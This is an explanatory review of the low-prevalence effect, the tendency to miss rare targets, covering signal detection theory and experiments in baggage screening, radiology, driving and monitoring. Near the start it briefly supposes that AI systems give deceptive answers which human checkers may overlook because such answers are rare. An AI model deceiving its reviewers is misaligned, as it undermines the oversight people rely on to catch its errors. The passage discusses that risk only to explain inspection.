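# Missing rare flaws: the low-prevalence effect in baggage screening, radiology and the rating of AI output

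## Prevalence, misses and false alarms

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare than when it is common. Someone checking X-ray images of luggage for knives will, on average, overlook a larger share of the knives if one bag in a hundred contains one than if every second bag does, even though the knives and bags look the same in both cases. Psychologists call the thing an inspector has to find the target. Prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain a target.

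The effect matters because much inspection work involves looking for rare things. Airport screeners look for weapons, and radiologists look for tumours in the mammograms (breast X-rays) of women who mostly have none. People who check AI systems' answers for deception are in the same position if deceptive answers are rare.

How rare the targets are depends on what one counts. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints at American airports, reported that its officers found 6,678 firearms among more than 904 million passengers in 2024, or 7.4 per million (TSA, 2025). A second release reported over 2 billion carry-on items that year, or roughly one gun found for every 300,000 items (TSA, 2025). Any guns that officers missed would make the true prevalence higher, but it would reach 1% of items only if officers missed about 3,000 guns for each one they found. Screeners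 also look for other prohibited items, and counting all of them, including penknives, would give a higher figure.

Cancers are much more common in screening mammograms than guns are in hand luggage, but their prevalence is still under 1%. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women who attend screening have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Dutch figures are somewhat higher. In *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis*, a study of 901,133 examinations between 1999 and 2019, radiologists found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 first screens and 6.2 per 1,000 later ones. Doctors diagnosed a further 1.8 and 1.6 per 1,000, respectively, between screening rounds; these are called interval cancers. Reviewers of the earlier mammograms judged that radiologists had missed about a quarter of these, so even the prevalence of visible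 cancers depends partly on judgement. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* uses a lower figure, the Australian incidence rate of 0.115%.

H. L. Kundel suggested in 1982 that low prevalence could bias radiologists' decisions, and later experiments with radiologists gave mixed results, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Psychologists who study vision later took up the question with airport baggage in mind. In the founding experiment, reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), misses rose from 7% at 50% prevalence to 30% at 1%, according to figures in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Older research on vigilance had pointed the same way, but its subjects waited for signals that came and went, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen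 until the radiologist moves on.

### The four outcomes of an inspection

An inspector deciding whether a target is present can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. In baggage screening, stopping a bag that contains a weapon is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Stopping a harmless bag is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection.

The miss rate is the share of targets that the inspector does not report, or one minus the hit rate. The false alarm rate is the share of target-free items that the inspector reports as containing a target. The two rates have different denominators, which makes a large difference when targets are rare. If a screener checks 10,000 bags at 1% prevalence, 100 bags hold a weapon and 9,900 do not. Ten misses are then a miss rate of 10%, while ten false alarms are a false alarm rate of about 0.1%.

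### Sensitivity and criterion

Two inspectors can be equally good at seeing weapons and still have very different miss rates if one is readier to say "yes". Signal detection theory, a mathematical theory of decisions under noise, separates the ability to see weapons from the readiness to say "yes".

The theory supposes that every item leaves the inspector with some amount of evidence, which a single number x can express. The evidence is noisy. A hairdryer at an odd angle may look rather like a gun, and a real gun under a laptop may look like nothing much. Over many target-free items, x follows a bell curve with its centre at −d′/2. Over many items that do contain a target, it follows a bell curve of the same width (a standard deviation of 1) with its centre at +d′/2. The distance between the two centres is d′, "d-prime", the inspector's sensitivity: how well he or she can tell targets from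 non-targets. (Doctors use the word sensitivity for the hit rate, which is a different quantity.)

The inspector also needs a cut-off. He or she says "yes" when x is larger than some value c, the criterion. At c = 0 the cut-off sits halfway between the two curves. A positive c means that the inspector demands more evidence before reporting anything. The two rates follow directly:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

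false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Raising c lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so an inspector who demands more evidence before reporting a target raises fewer false alarms but misses more targets. Only a larger d′ can reduce both kinds of error at once, and that requires better eyesight, training or images.

Researchers work backwards from the observed hit and false alarm rates to d′ and c. They convert each rate to the z value with that proportion below it, then take the difference as d′ and the negative of their average as c. This is awkward when targets are rare. An experiment of 1,000 trials at 1% prevalence contains ten targets, and a participant who finds all ten has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. Caruso and colleagues used a standard correction, replacing a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where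 N is the number of trials used to calculate the rate. A perfect score on ten targets becomes 95%.

When targets are rare, people seem to see about as well as when they are more common, but to say "yes" less readily. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each setting a low prevalence (1–30%) against a medium one (40–60%). They measured the changes in Hedges' g, where 1 is one standard deviation. At low prevalence, the criterion was more conservative by 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

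The 1.80 estimate may be too high, though the direction of the shift looks reliable. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a pattern that appears when journals don't publish weak results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Caruso and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to real differences between experiments. They also calculated that a new study's result should fall between 0.10 and 3.50, a range that is entirely on the conservative side, but only just at its lower end. Most of the experiments used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, which is low for a laboratory but very high for an airport.

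### The best criterion for a rare target

We can use the theory to check whether a shift towards "no" reflects laziness or inattention by working out where a perfectly rational inspector would put the criterion.

Suppose that the inspector regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad and wants to make as few errors as possible. The right policy is then to say "yes" exactly when a target is more likely than not. Before the inspector looks, the odds that an item contains a target are p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. Looking yields evidence x, and x multiplies those odds by exp(d′x), the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at that point. The odds pass one to one when x exceeds

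c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

and that is the best criterion. It depends on how rare targets are as well as on how well the inspector sees.

An inspector with d′ = 2.5 performs decently. At 50% prevalence the logarithm is zero, so the best c is 0, and the inspector misses about 11% of targets and raises false alarms on about 11% of the other items. At 1% prevalence the best c is ln(99)/2.5, or about 1.84, which gives a hit rate of Φ(−0.59), or 28%, and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The inspector now misses 72% of targets, even though d′ has not changed and c is still the best choice for the prevalence.

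| Prevalence | Best criterion (equal costs) | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.88 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1.84 | 72% | 0.1% |
| 0.35% (about that of North American breast screening) | 2.26 | 84% | 0.02% |

This policy is best if the goal is to make the fewest total errors. Among 10,000 items at 1% prevalence, an inspector who kept c at 0 would miss about 11 targets and wrongly report about 1,046 harmless items. Moving c to 1.84 would add about 61 misses but prevent more than 1,000 false alarms, reducing total errors from about 1,057 to 82.

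So missing more targets can be a rational response when targets are rare. The formula also predicts that c rises with each drop in prevalence, and Caruso and colleagues did find larger shifts where the gap between the two prevalences was larger. They describe the relation as roughly linear. The formula gives a curve that steepens as targets get rarer, but it bends most sharply below 1%, where there are few experiments.

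The model treats the evidence from an item as arriving all at once, but a real searcher also has to decide how long to keep looking (the quitting threshold). Someone who gives up early may never look at the part of the picture where the target is.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Almost nobody thinks that the two errors are equally bad in a cancer clinic or at an airport. A false alarm there means a second test or a few minutes with an open suitcase. If a miss costs K times as much as a false alarm, the inspector should say "yes" whenever the probability of a target exceeds 1/(1 + K), and the best criterion becomes

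c = (ln((1 − p)/p) − ln K)/d′

Treating a miss as worse than a false alarm counteracts the effect of rarity on the best criterion. At 1% prevalence there are 99 target-free items for every target, so if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two logarithms cancel and the best criterion returns to 0. The inspector should then behave exactly as at 50% prevalence and miss 11% of targets. If each false alarm counts as 1, the errors on the 10,000 items total about 2,090 at c = 0. They total about 7,160, more than three times as much, at c = 1.84, which was the best criterion when the two errors were equally bad.

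The low-prevalence effect is an error to the extent that it shifts people towards "no" further than the relative harm of misses and false alarms justifies. When a miss means an undetected tumour and a false alarm means a repeat examination, very little of the shift may be justified.

Keeping the criterion neutral (c = 0) has a drawback, however, because at 1% prevalence only about one report in thirteen is correct. For guns in carry-on items, at one in 300,000, the neutral criterion would be right only if a missed gun were as bad as 300,000 needless bag searches, or 25,000 hours of work at five minutes a search. Most people would accept that much searching to avoid missing a bomb, but it is less obvious that they would for a pistol that its owner forgot to unpack. An inspector with d′ = 2.5 who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would let more than 99.9% of the guns through, which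 nobody would accept either. The right criterion lies somewhere between these two, and choosing it requires deciding how bad a miss is compared with a needless search.

Real radiologists do not weigh the two errors equally. In the Dutch programme, they recalled 5,259 women for further tests after a first screen, and 744 of them (14%) had cancer. At later screens, 31% of the recalled women had cancer. Radiologists who minimised the number of errors would recall a woman only if she more probably had cancer than not, and well over half of the women they recalled would have it. Every recalled woman's probability of cancer must be above the radiologist's threshold, so the threshold at first screens cannot be higher than the 14% average. On this model, a miss therefore counts for at least six false alarms. These figures don't show whether that weighting is right.

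There is also some laboratory evidence that rewards can shift a searcher's criterion. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people who searched for several targets at once were slower to find the rarer ones and missed more of them, but reward reduced the effect.

### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

The percentage of right answers is the most familiar measure of an inspector's work, but it is close to useless when targets are rare. At 1% prevalence, someone who answers "no" to everything without looking is right 99% of the time. If guns in American carry-on items were the only target, the same person would score above 99.999%.

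The inspector with d′ = 2.5 and c = 0, who finds 89% of the targets, has an accuracy of 89%. Ranking staff by accuracy would put this inspector ten points behind one who never looks. Even the best equal-cost policy, at c = 1.84, reaches only 99.2%. Accuracy is a weighted average of the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, and at 1% prevalence the hit rate has a weight of one hundredth, so an inspector who went from finding every target to finding none could lose only one point.

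The miss rate alone can't replace accuracy, because a screener who stops every bag misses nothing. Measuring performance takes both the miss rate and the false alarm rate, or d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias). The false alarm rate is easy to estimate because most items contain no target. The miss rate is harder to estimate because targets are rare. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 items contain about ten targets, so one extra miss raises the miss rate by about ten percentage points. Estimating it to within a few points takes several hundred targets, which means tens of thousands of items unless someone plants targets.

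## How many rare targets people miss in the laboratory

Nobody can count the guns that get past airport screeners. In a laboratory, experimenters put the targets into the pictures, so they know exactly how many there are. They can also make the targets rarer while keeping everything else the same, which an airport or a hospital can't do.

### The 2005 experiment

Wolfe and colleagues gave 12 people a simulated baggage-screening task. Each picture showed overlapping, semi-transparent greyscale photographs of objects on a noisy background, much like an X-ray of a full suitcase. Participants decided whether each picture contained a target, which was a tool, and received points as feedback.

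Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They reported a tool in only 0.03% of the pictures that had none.

The 30% miss rate at 1% prevalence is based on few targets. Each participant judged 2,000 pictures but saw only 20 tools, so each miss raised that person's miss rate by five percentage points. Someone who misses 30% of tools in the long run could easily miss 20% or 40% of a set of 20 by chance. The 12 participants together saw about 240 tools, which reduces the chance error in the average to around three points. That error is much too small to explain the gap between 7% and 30%.

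Participants also get less practice with rare targets. Someone who has seen only a handful of tools may be worse at recognising them, and so miss more of them for a reason that has little to do with expecting the answer to be "no". Wolfe and colleagues checked this, and unfamiliarity did not seem to account for the extra misses.

The experiment was less informative about whether people saw the tools less well or demanded more evidence before reporting them. A higher criterion should produce more misses and fewer false alarms, but the false alarm rate was only 0.03%, so it had little room to fall. If we assume that this rate was the same at both prevalences, the usual calculation gives a d′ of about 4.9 at 50% prevalence and 4.0 at 1%, as if people had become worse at seeing tools. In 2007, Wolfe and a larger team published a follow-up with harder tasks, in which people did raise false alarms.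 The team attributed the extra misses to a more conservative criterion and found no loss of sensitivity.

People can miss more targets even when prevalence is well above 1%, though at moderate prevalence it is harder to say why. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, had students search cluttered X-ray images of bags, each shown for four seconds, for pieces of sharp glass and metal tools. Over 400 bags, students found 75% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 57% when a fifth did. But the first group had 200 targets to learn from and the second only 80. When both groups then searched 100 bags at 20% prevalence, the first group still found 78%. Perhaps these students needed more than 100 bags to adjust to rarer targets, or perhaps much of the original gap came from practice. With 12 students in each group,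 the experiment is too small to distinguish these explanations.

### Items too rare for a laboratory session

An experiment like the one from 2005 becomes impractical at much lower prevalence. Showing one person 20 targets at 0.05% prevalence takes 40,000 pictures, or about 22 hours of work at two seconds a picture.

Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, got around this by using records from Airport Scanner, a mobile-phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of carry-on luggage for contraband such as water bottles, scissors, guns and dynamite. Kedlin, which makes the game, supplied anonymous data. Accounts differ on how much data it supplied. The paper's abstract gives "millions of trials", Wired's *Study* gives 20 million searches between December 2012 and March 2013, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*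 gives about 200 million. Even 20 million is more than 800 times the number of pictures in the 1% condition of the 2005 experiment. In that many searches, an item that appears in one bag in a thousand would turn up 20,000 times.

Players had 78 illegal items to look for, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They missed these very rare items 73% of the time, compared with 8% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

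Between the extremes, detection followed a logarithmic curve, which accounted for about 92% of the variation (adjusted R² = 0.92). On such a curve, each tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by the same number of percentage points, so detection falls as much when frequency drops from 1% to 0.1% as when it drops from 10% to 1%. The curve can't continue forever, since detection can't go below zero, but over the range in the game it implies that small differences between very low frequencies matter a great deal.

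These frequencies are for single kinds of item, unlike the prevalences in the 2005 experiment. Some items in the game each appeared in over 1% of bags, so the share of bags with something illegal in them must have been higher. A player could regularly find contraband and still miss most of the dynamite. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* offers some laboratory support for this kind of effect. In an experiment it reports, people looked for more than one type of target, and they missed the same type more often when it was the relatively rare one.

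In real inspection, too, a particular kind of target can be much rarer than targets overall. Mitroff's example is mammography, where between 0.5% and 1% of examinations may show a cancer, but any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. Architectural distortions, places where the breast tissue looks pulled out of its normal pattern, appear in fewer than 0.05% of cases. A radiologist who keeps the overall cancer rate in mind might still be badly prepared for one of the rarer signs.

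The main reason for caution about the 27% is that rare items in the game differed from common ones in more than their rarity. They had different shapes, and some may have been harder to spot at any frequency. Players had also had fewer chances to learn what the rare ones looked like. Experiments that show people the same kind of target at two prevalences avoid the problem of different shapes. Some of the 73% may be objects that players looked straight at without knowing they were forbidden. Trained screeners should make this mistake less often, at least with weapons that their training covers.

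The players also weren't screeners. They were playing on their phones, nobody checked whether they were paying attention, and a missed bomb had no consequences outside the game. But they had chosen to play and presumably wanted to do well, so it isn't clear whether these differences raised or lowered the detection rate. It seems safest to conclude from the game that detection falls steeply below 1%, and not to treat 27% as an estimate for a checkpoint or a clinic. In a Duke University release carried by Medical Xpress (2013), Mitroff says that the situation in the game "may be" what happens in many real searches. The Association for Psychological Science's version drops the "may", but the cautious wording fits the evidence better. Mitroff also said that his group had replicated the result several times and by then had data from about 1.5 billion trials, but more data from the same game can't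 show how well it represents real searches.

Even the game's targets aren't as rare as the ones that matter most at airports. Its threshold for a very rare item, 0.15%, is about 450 times the rate at which American screeners find guns in carry-on items.

### Pooling the experiments

Single experiments on rare targets are almost unavoidably small, so it helps to combine them. Todd Horowitz, who had worked on the 2005 experiment, pooled 37 effects from 13 publications in his review *Prevalence in visual search* (2017). He found that the low-prevalence effect was robust and that it came from a shift in the criterion, with no comparable change in sensitivity. The shifts were smaller in experiments with simulated baggage than in those where people looked for simple shapes.

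The larger analysis by Caruso and colleagues, with 62 effects, agreed with Horowitz's main result but did not reproduce the differences between baggage and shapes. One possible reason is that Horowitz described no adjustment for results from the same publication. Three baggage experiments from one laboratory share equipment, pictures and habits, so counting them as independent findings can make a laboratory's peculiarities look like an effect of baggage. Caruso and colleagues corrected for this, but they also used a different set of studies, because they couldn't get the data for all of Horowitz's. They also had too few experiments with shapes for a reliable comparison.

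Their criterion shift of 1.80 is in standard deviations, not in units of c. (The paper gives it as −1.80 because it subtracts the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence one.) The shift is very large by the standards of psychology. If criteria at medium prevalence follow a bell curve, the average person at low prevalence demands more evidence than about 96% of people do at medium prevalence.

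The small change in sensitivity (0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37) is an average over experiments that differed quite a lot. Caruso and colleagues calculate that the change in a new experiment could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.66 to 0.92. A single study with better or worse sensitivity for rare targets is therefore consistent with the overall result, but its result may well reflect something particular to its task.

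The criterion shift was larger by 0.97 in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right than in experiments without feedback. The confidence interval for this difference is wide, from 0.08 to 1.86, and the comparison is between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Many inspectors get little immediate feedback, so Caruso and colleagues conclude that experiments which give it after each trial may overestimate the effect in such jobs. Feedback at the end of each block of trials made no detectable difference, though all six estimates behind that finding came from one publication.

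The shift also grew with the gap between the two prevalences, by about 0.054 for each percentage point. The gaps ranged from 25 to 48 points, so the widest gap should produce a shift about 1.2 larger than the narrowest.

Extending this line to lower prevalences would be a mistake. The line depends on differences in percentage points, and 50% differs from 1% by 49 points and from 0.01% by 49.99. It therefore predicts that making targets a hundred times rarer would add only about 0.05 to the shift. Signal detection theory predicts a much larger change. For an error-minimising inspector with d′ = 2.5, the best criterion rises by about 1.8 between 1% and 0.01%, almost exactly as much as it rises between 50% and 1%. The logarithmic curve from the phone game also suggests that such differences matter.

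Caruso and colleagues could not have tested this, because they included only low-prevalence conditions between 1% and 30%. Their figure of 1.80 therefore includes no data on prevalences as low as those of breast cancer or guns. Neither the 2005 experiment nor the phone game is among their 29 publications, so these two are useful as separate evidence.

The figure may be somewhat inflated even for the range it covers, because small studies found larger shifts than big ones. Caruso and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work in English, so they would have left out any unpublished experiment that found no effect. It would be reasonable to give more weight to the larger studies and expect a figure below 1.80.

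### Moving scenes and continuous monitoring

A suitcase on an X-ray screen stays still, and in most experiments participants can look at the picture for as long as they like. But drivers, lifeguards and security guards watch changing scenes, and may have a fraction of a second to notice something.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested this with dashboard-camera footage. Licensed drivers watched silent clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether they saw a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. In one session 220 of 440 clips (50%) contained a hazard, and in another 20 of 500 (4%) did. The program drew the hazards for both sessions at random from the same collection and never showed anyone the same clip twice.

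The 16 participants in the first experiment missed 18.2% of the hazards at 50% prevalence and 39.7% at 4%. Their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, and it fell in all 16 people. The 2005 experiment had too few false alarms to show such a fall. The criterion c rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while d′ did not differ significantly (2.31 at high prevalence and 2.53 at low prevalence). The result was almost the same using only the first 40 clips of the 50% session, which contained about 20 hazards, so the unequal number of hazards doesn't explain it. The effect disappeared in a version where participants did not learn after each clip whether they had been right.

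With a d′ of 2.53 and a prevalence of 4%, the criterion that minimises errors is ln(24)/2.53, or about 1.26, and an observer who used it would miss half the hazards. The participants moved towards this criterion but reached only about 79% of its value, so they missed fewer hazards than an observer minimising errors would have. Whether they missed too many depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If failing to notice a hazard is at least 24 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, which seems a modest assumption about driving, the best criterion at 4% prevalence is zero or lower, and the participants were much too reluctant to report hazards.

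In a further experiment, 32 people missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%. This comparison is useful because it doesn't rely on a 50% condition, which no driver would ever meet. But the result is noisy, because each person saw only five hazards at 1% prevalence, so one miss changed that person's miss rate by 20 percentage points.

The participants weren't driving, and a third of a second is a very short look at a road. A driver has usually also seen the preceding scene, although Kosovicheva and colleagues cite earlier work in which this extra context made little difference to hazard detection. They also describe a driving-simulator study by Beanland and colleagues (2014), in which people reported every bus and motorcycle they saw along a route and were slower to notice whichever type of vehicle was uncommon on that drive.

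There is less evidence on continuous monitoring, where the task isn't divided into separate pictures. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) modelled their task on lifeguarding. Participants watched between 8 and 20 grey discs that kept fading and brightening, out of step with one another, and looked for any disc that stayed faint for longer than usual, much as a lifeguard looks for a swimmer who doesn't come back up. Targets occurred with a probability of 0.25 for some participants and 0.75 for others, and the 0.25 group showed the low-prevalence effect. A probability of 0.25 is hardly rare, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists in this kind of task than of how large it would be at a real swimming pool.

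Simulated video surveillance comes closer to real rarity. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a study, supported by Carnegie Mellon University and the Army Research Laboratory, in which participants watching several camera feeds failed to detect threats correctly about 45% of the time when only two occurred in two hours. Two threats per person is a very small sample. Two hours of watching also tires people, and tired people miss common targets too.

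## Why people miss rare targets

An inspector can miss a target by not looking at it, by looking at it and judging it harmless, or by pressing the wrong key and recognising the target a moment later. Psychologists have argued since the 2005 experiment about which of these errors becomes more common when targets are rare. The answer affects how far the laboratory figures apply elsewhere, because pressing the wrong key should matter little to a radiologist who has a minute to look at each image and can go back to it.

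### Hasty key presses

Someone who has pressed the "no" key several hundred times in a row may start pressing it before they have finished looking. When a target appears, they press "no" and notice the target just as the picture vanishes. Fleck and Mitroff tested this explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) by giving people a key that took back their last answer.

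Twenty young adults looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Each picture showed 3 to 18 greyscale objects on a white background, with no overlaps. Everyone judged 200 pictures at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%, without feedback on their answers. Ten of them had the correction key, which let them correct their previous answer while looking at the next picture.

| Prevalence | Misses, no correction key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
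|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The two groups missed about equally many tools at first, but the people with the key then corrected many of their misses. Misses made up 94.4% of the responses they corrected. Response times suggest that people without the key also noticed some of their mistakes. In the 2% block they were on average 161 milliseconds slower just after missing a tool than just before it, although nothing on the screen had shown that they were wrong.

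Fleck and Mitroff's data don't establish their conclusion that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct them. After corrections, people still missed 10% of the tools at 2% prevalence and 4% at 50%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with ten people and 20 rare tools each, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference of that size. Corrections removed about 63% of the misses at 2% prevalence, and people apparently never knew they had missed the rest.

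Members of Wolfe's laboratory responded in 2009 with three experiments on realistic X-ray images of luggage. Letting people correct their answers did not remove the low-prevalence effect.

Both results can be right, because a correction key fixes only the mistakes that people notice. A hammer by itself on a white background is hard to overlook and hard to confuse with a bird, so many of the misses in Fleck and Mitroff's pictures were probably slips. People may never notice a knife lying edge-on under a laptop, and then they have no reason to correct their answer. Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, had already found the effect in both slow, difficult searches and very easy ones, but it differed in kind between the two.

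Fleck and Mitroff called the link between their task and baggage screening tenuous. They also thought that hasty answers were an unlikely cause of misses in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Airport screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag, which is closer to the laboratory's pace. But a screener who realises a second too late that a bag contained a gun can often still stop the bag before it leaves the machine. Hasty slips are therefore probably the laboratory misses that matter least at a checkpoint, and misses in which people never noticed the tool are a better guide to what gets through.

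### Stricter judgement and shorter searches

Wolfe and his co-authors originally attributed the effect to speed. As people correctly answer "no" again and again, they end their searches sooner, and eventually they stop before they would have found the target. Fleck and Mitroff also found that people answered about a quarter of a second faster on the pictures leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit.

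If people missed rare targets only because they answered too fast, slowing them down should prevent the extra misses. In 2007, a team led by Wolfe tried this by giving people "speeding tickets", penalties for answering too fast, but miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff objected that the penalties gave people a second task, watching the clock, and that people might have avoided tickets by starting to search later rather than searching for longer.

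Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) tested the speed explanation better by making targets extremely common. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search contained a target. If repeating an answer simply makes it fast and careless, people should have pressed "yes" quickly and raised many false alarms. They did raise more false alarms, because their criterion had moved towards "yes", but their "yes" answers were no faster. In a second experiment, prevalence changed over the course of 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to say "no" changed with it, but sensitivity and the time they took to report a target did not.

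In Wolfe and Van Wert's explanation, people examine the objects in a picture one after another, apply their criterion for calling something a target to each, and stop when they reach their quitting threshold. Low prevalence makes the criterion stricter, so people are more likely to reject a target they have examined. It also lowers the quitting threshold, so they are more likely to stop before they examine the target.

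An invented example shows how quitting sooner and judging more strictly combine. Suppose that a bag contains 20 objects, one of them a knife, and that the searcher examines them in random order. When knives are common, the searcher gives up after 16 objects and recognises 95% of the knives examined. The hit rate is 80% × 95%, or 76%, so the searcher misses 24% of the knives. When knives are rare, the searcher gives up after 12 objects and, being stricter, recognises only 85% of the knives examined. The hit rate falls to 60% × 85%, or 51%, and the miss rate roughly doubles to 49%. Quitting sooner alone would have raised the miss rate to 43%, and stricter judgement alone would have raised it to 32%.

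Both changes also reduce false alarms, since a searcher who examines fewer objects has fewer chances to mistake a hairdryer for a gun. You therefore can't tell from the hit and false alarm rates alone which has changed. The usual calculation of c combines them into a single shift towards "no", so the large criterion shift that Caruso and colleagues found by pooling experiments may well include some early quitting. The time people take to say "no" helps separate the two, because it mostly depends on how long they search.

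The second experiment also suggested that people estimate how rare targets are from roughly their last 48 trials. At 1% prevalence, a run of 48 pictures contains no target about 62% of the time. So for most of the session, someone searching at 1% has the same recent experience as someone searching for a target that never appears. At the rate of guns in American carry-on items, practically every run of 48 items contains no gun.

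### Targets that people look at and don't recognise

An eye tracker can show whether a person who missed a target ever looked at it. In an experiment by Chad Peltier and Mark Becker with targets at 10% prevalence, people had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses. In the other 24%, they had looked at it but failed to identify it. These figures, reported in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), fit Wolfe and Van Wert's account well. Most of the misses seem to result from stopping too soon, and a minority from a strict criterion.

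*Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) describes four experiments, some with eye tracking and some with rapid serial displays, which show pictures one after another at a fixed pace. Viewers of these displays can't end the search early and don't fall into a rhythm of pressing "no", but they still missed more of the targets when targets were rare. In the eye-tracking experiments, people also took longer to decide after looking at a target when it was rare, as one would expect if they were demanding more evidence.

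The share of misses in which people never look at the target probably varies a good deal between tasks. *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, another eye-movement study, found no evidence that prevalence affected how long people took to first look at the target. When people search for two targets at once, one in 45% of displays and the other in 5%, the extra misses of the rarer one seem to come mainly from failures to identify it. This is to be expected, because half of the displays contain a target and people therefore have no reason to give up early. The less familiar target is still harder to recognise.

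Having people search for two targets of unequal frequency holds the overall rate of "yes" answers steady, which makes early quitting, boredom and habitual key presses poor explanations for any difference in how often people miss each one. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that the effect of rarity depends on how hard the target is to find. Relative rarity raised misses for targets that differed from the other objects in orientation, but not for targets that differed in colour, which people hardly ever missed anyway.

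Becker and colleagues then tested whether the low-prevalence effect persists when people have no search to quit. They recruited people online to look for a T or an L among 24 similar shapes. Some saw still displays, each of which stayed on the screen for six seconds whatever they pressed. Others saw the shapes drift continuously across the screen for 24 minutes and could respond only by reporting a target. If early quitting caused most of the low-prevalence effect, the effect should have been much smaller with moving shapes.

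In two experiments, people found a smaller share of rare targets than of common ones, and the gap was not clearly different between still and moving displays. In the first, with 193 people, those whose targets had 40% prevalence found 48.4% of them, and those whose targets had 10% prevalence found 43.5%. In the second, 115 people each searched for two targets, one at 40% prevalence and one at 10%. They found 41.4% of the more common target and 36.8% of the rarer one.

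Becker and colleagues attribute misses of rare targets to an activation threshold. On their account, the visual system makes a rough first pass over the whole scene and gives each object a level of activation, which is higher if the object stands out or resembles the target. Only objects above a threshold get a closer look. When targets are rare, the threshold rises, so more targets are never looked at closely, even if they drift through the area the person is watching.

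The paper's title overstates the case against early quitting. Each still picture stayed up for six seconds even if people answered sooner, so they gained nothing by answering early, and the experiment may have suppressed early quitting in both conditions. People did still say "no" about a quarter of a second sooner at low prevalence. The effect was only about five percentage points, so a reduction would be hard to detect. Becker and colleagues had no eye trackers and acknowledge that some people may have "quit" the moving display by looking away from the screen. The two thresholds are competing explanations, but their account also links them. People searching a still picture stop once they have checked everything above the activation threshold, so raising that threshold also makes them stop sooner.

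The moving-display result still makes it unlikely that early quitting is the only cause of misses. A security guard watching a live video feed can't hurry on to the next picture, but may miss rare events anyway.

### Mind wandering

People looking at hundreds of pictures with no target get bored and start thinking about something else. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether this explains the low-prevalence effect. Participants recruited online each searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether the participant had just been thinking about the search or about something else. Of the 60 people whose data they used, 33 saw targets in 50% of displays and 27 saw them in 10%. Participants received no feedback, so that learning of a mistake would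 not prompt them to answer "something else".

In a study by Dewis and colleagues, people whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and this effect was larger at 10% prevalence than at 50%. The best of their statistical models of the misses included mind wandering but not prevalence.

But the effect persisted among people who were on task. The model with both causes codes mind wandering as 0 for someone thinking about the search and 1 for someone thinking about something else, so its prevalence coefficient, 0.58 in log-odds (95% interval 0.37 to 0.80), describes people whose minds were on the search. If the model also codes the two prevalence groups one unit apart, these people's odds of finding a target were about 1.8 times as high at 50% prevalence as at 10%. An attentive person who misses 20% of targets at 10% prevalence would then miss about 12% at 50%. For someone thinking about something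 else, the corresponding miss rates would be about 34% and 20%. Both starting points are illustrative, but the ratios come from the model.

The model without prevalence did best, but only by a little. Its predictive accuracy was 0.7 points higher than that of the model with both prevalence and mind wandering, a difference well within its standard error of 1.9. A Bayes factor of nearly ten favoured it more clearly. However, each person saw only one prevalence, and all the main models gave every person an individual baseline for accuracy. Those baselines can absorb much of the difference between the two prevalence groups, so removing prevalence has little effect on the predictions. They can't stand in for mind wandering, which changes from moment to moment within the same person, and removing it made the predictions far worse. The comparison therefore shows that attention varies within people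 and that this matters, but it is a weak test of whether prevalence matters too.

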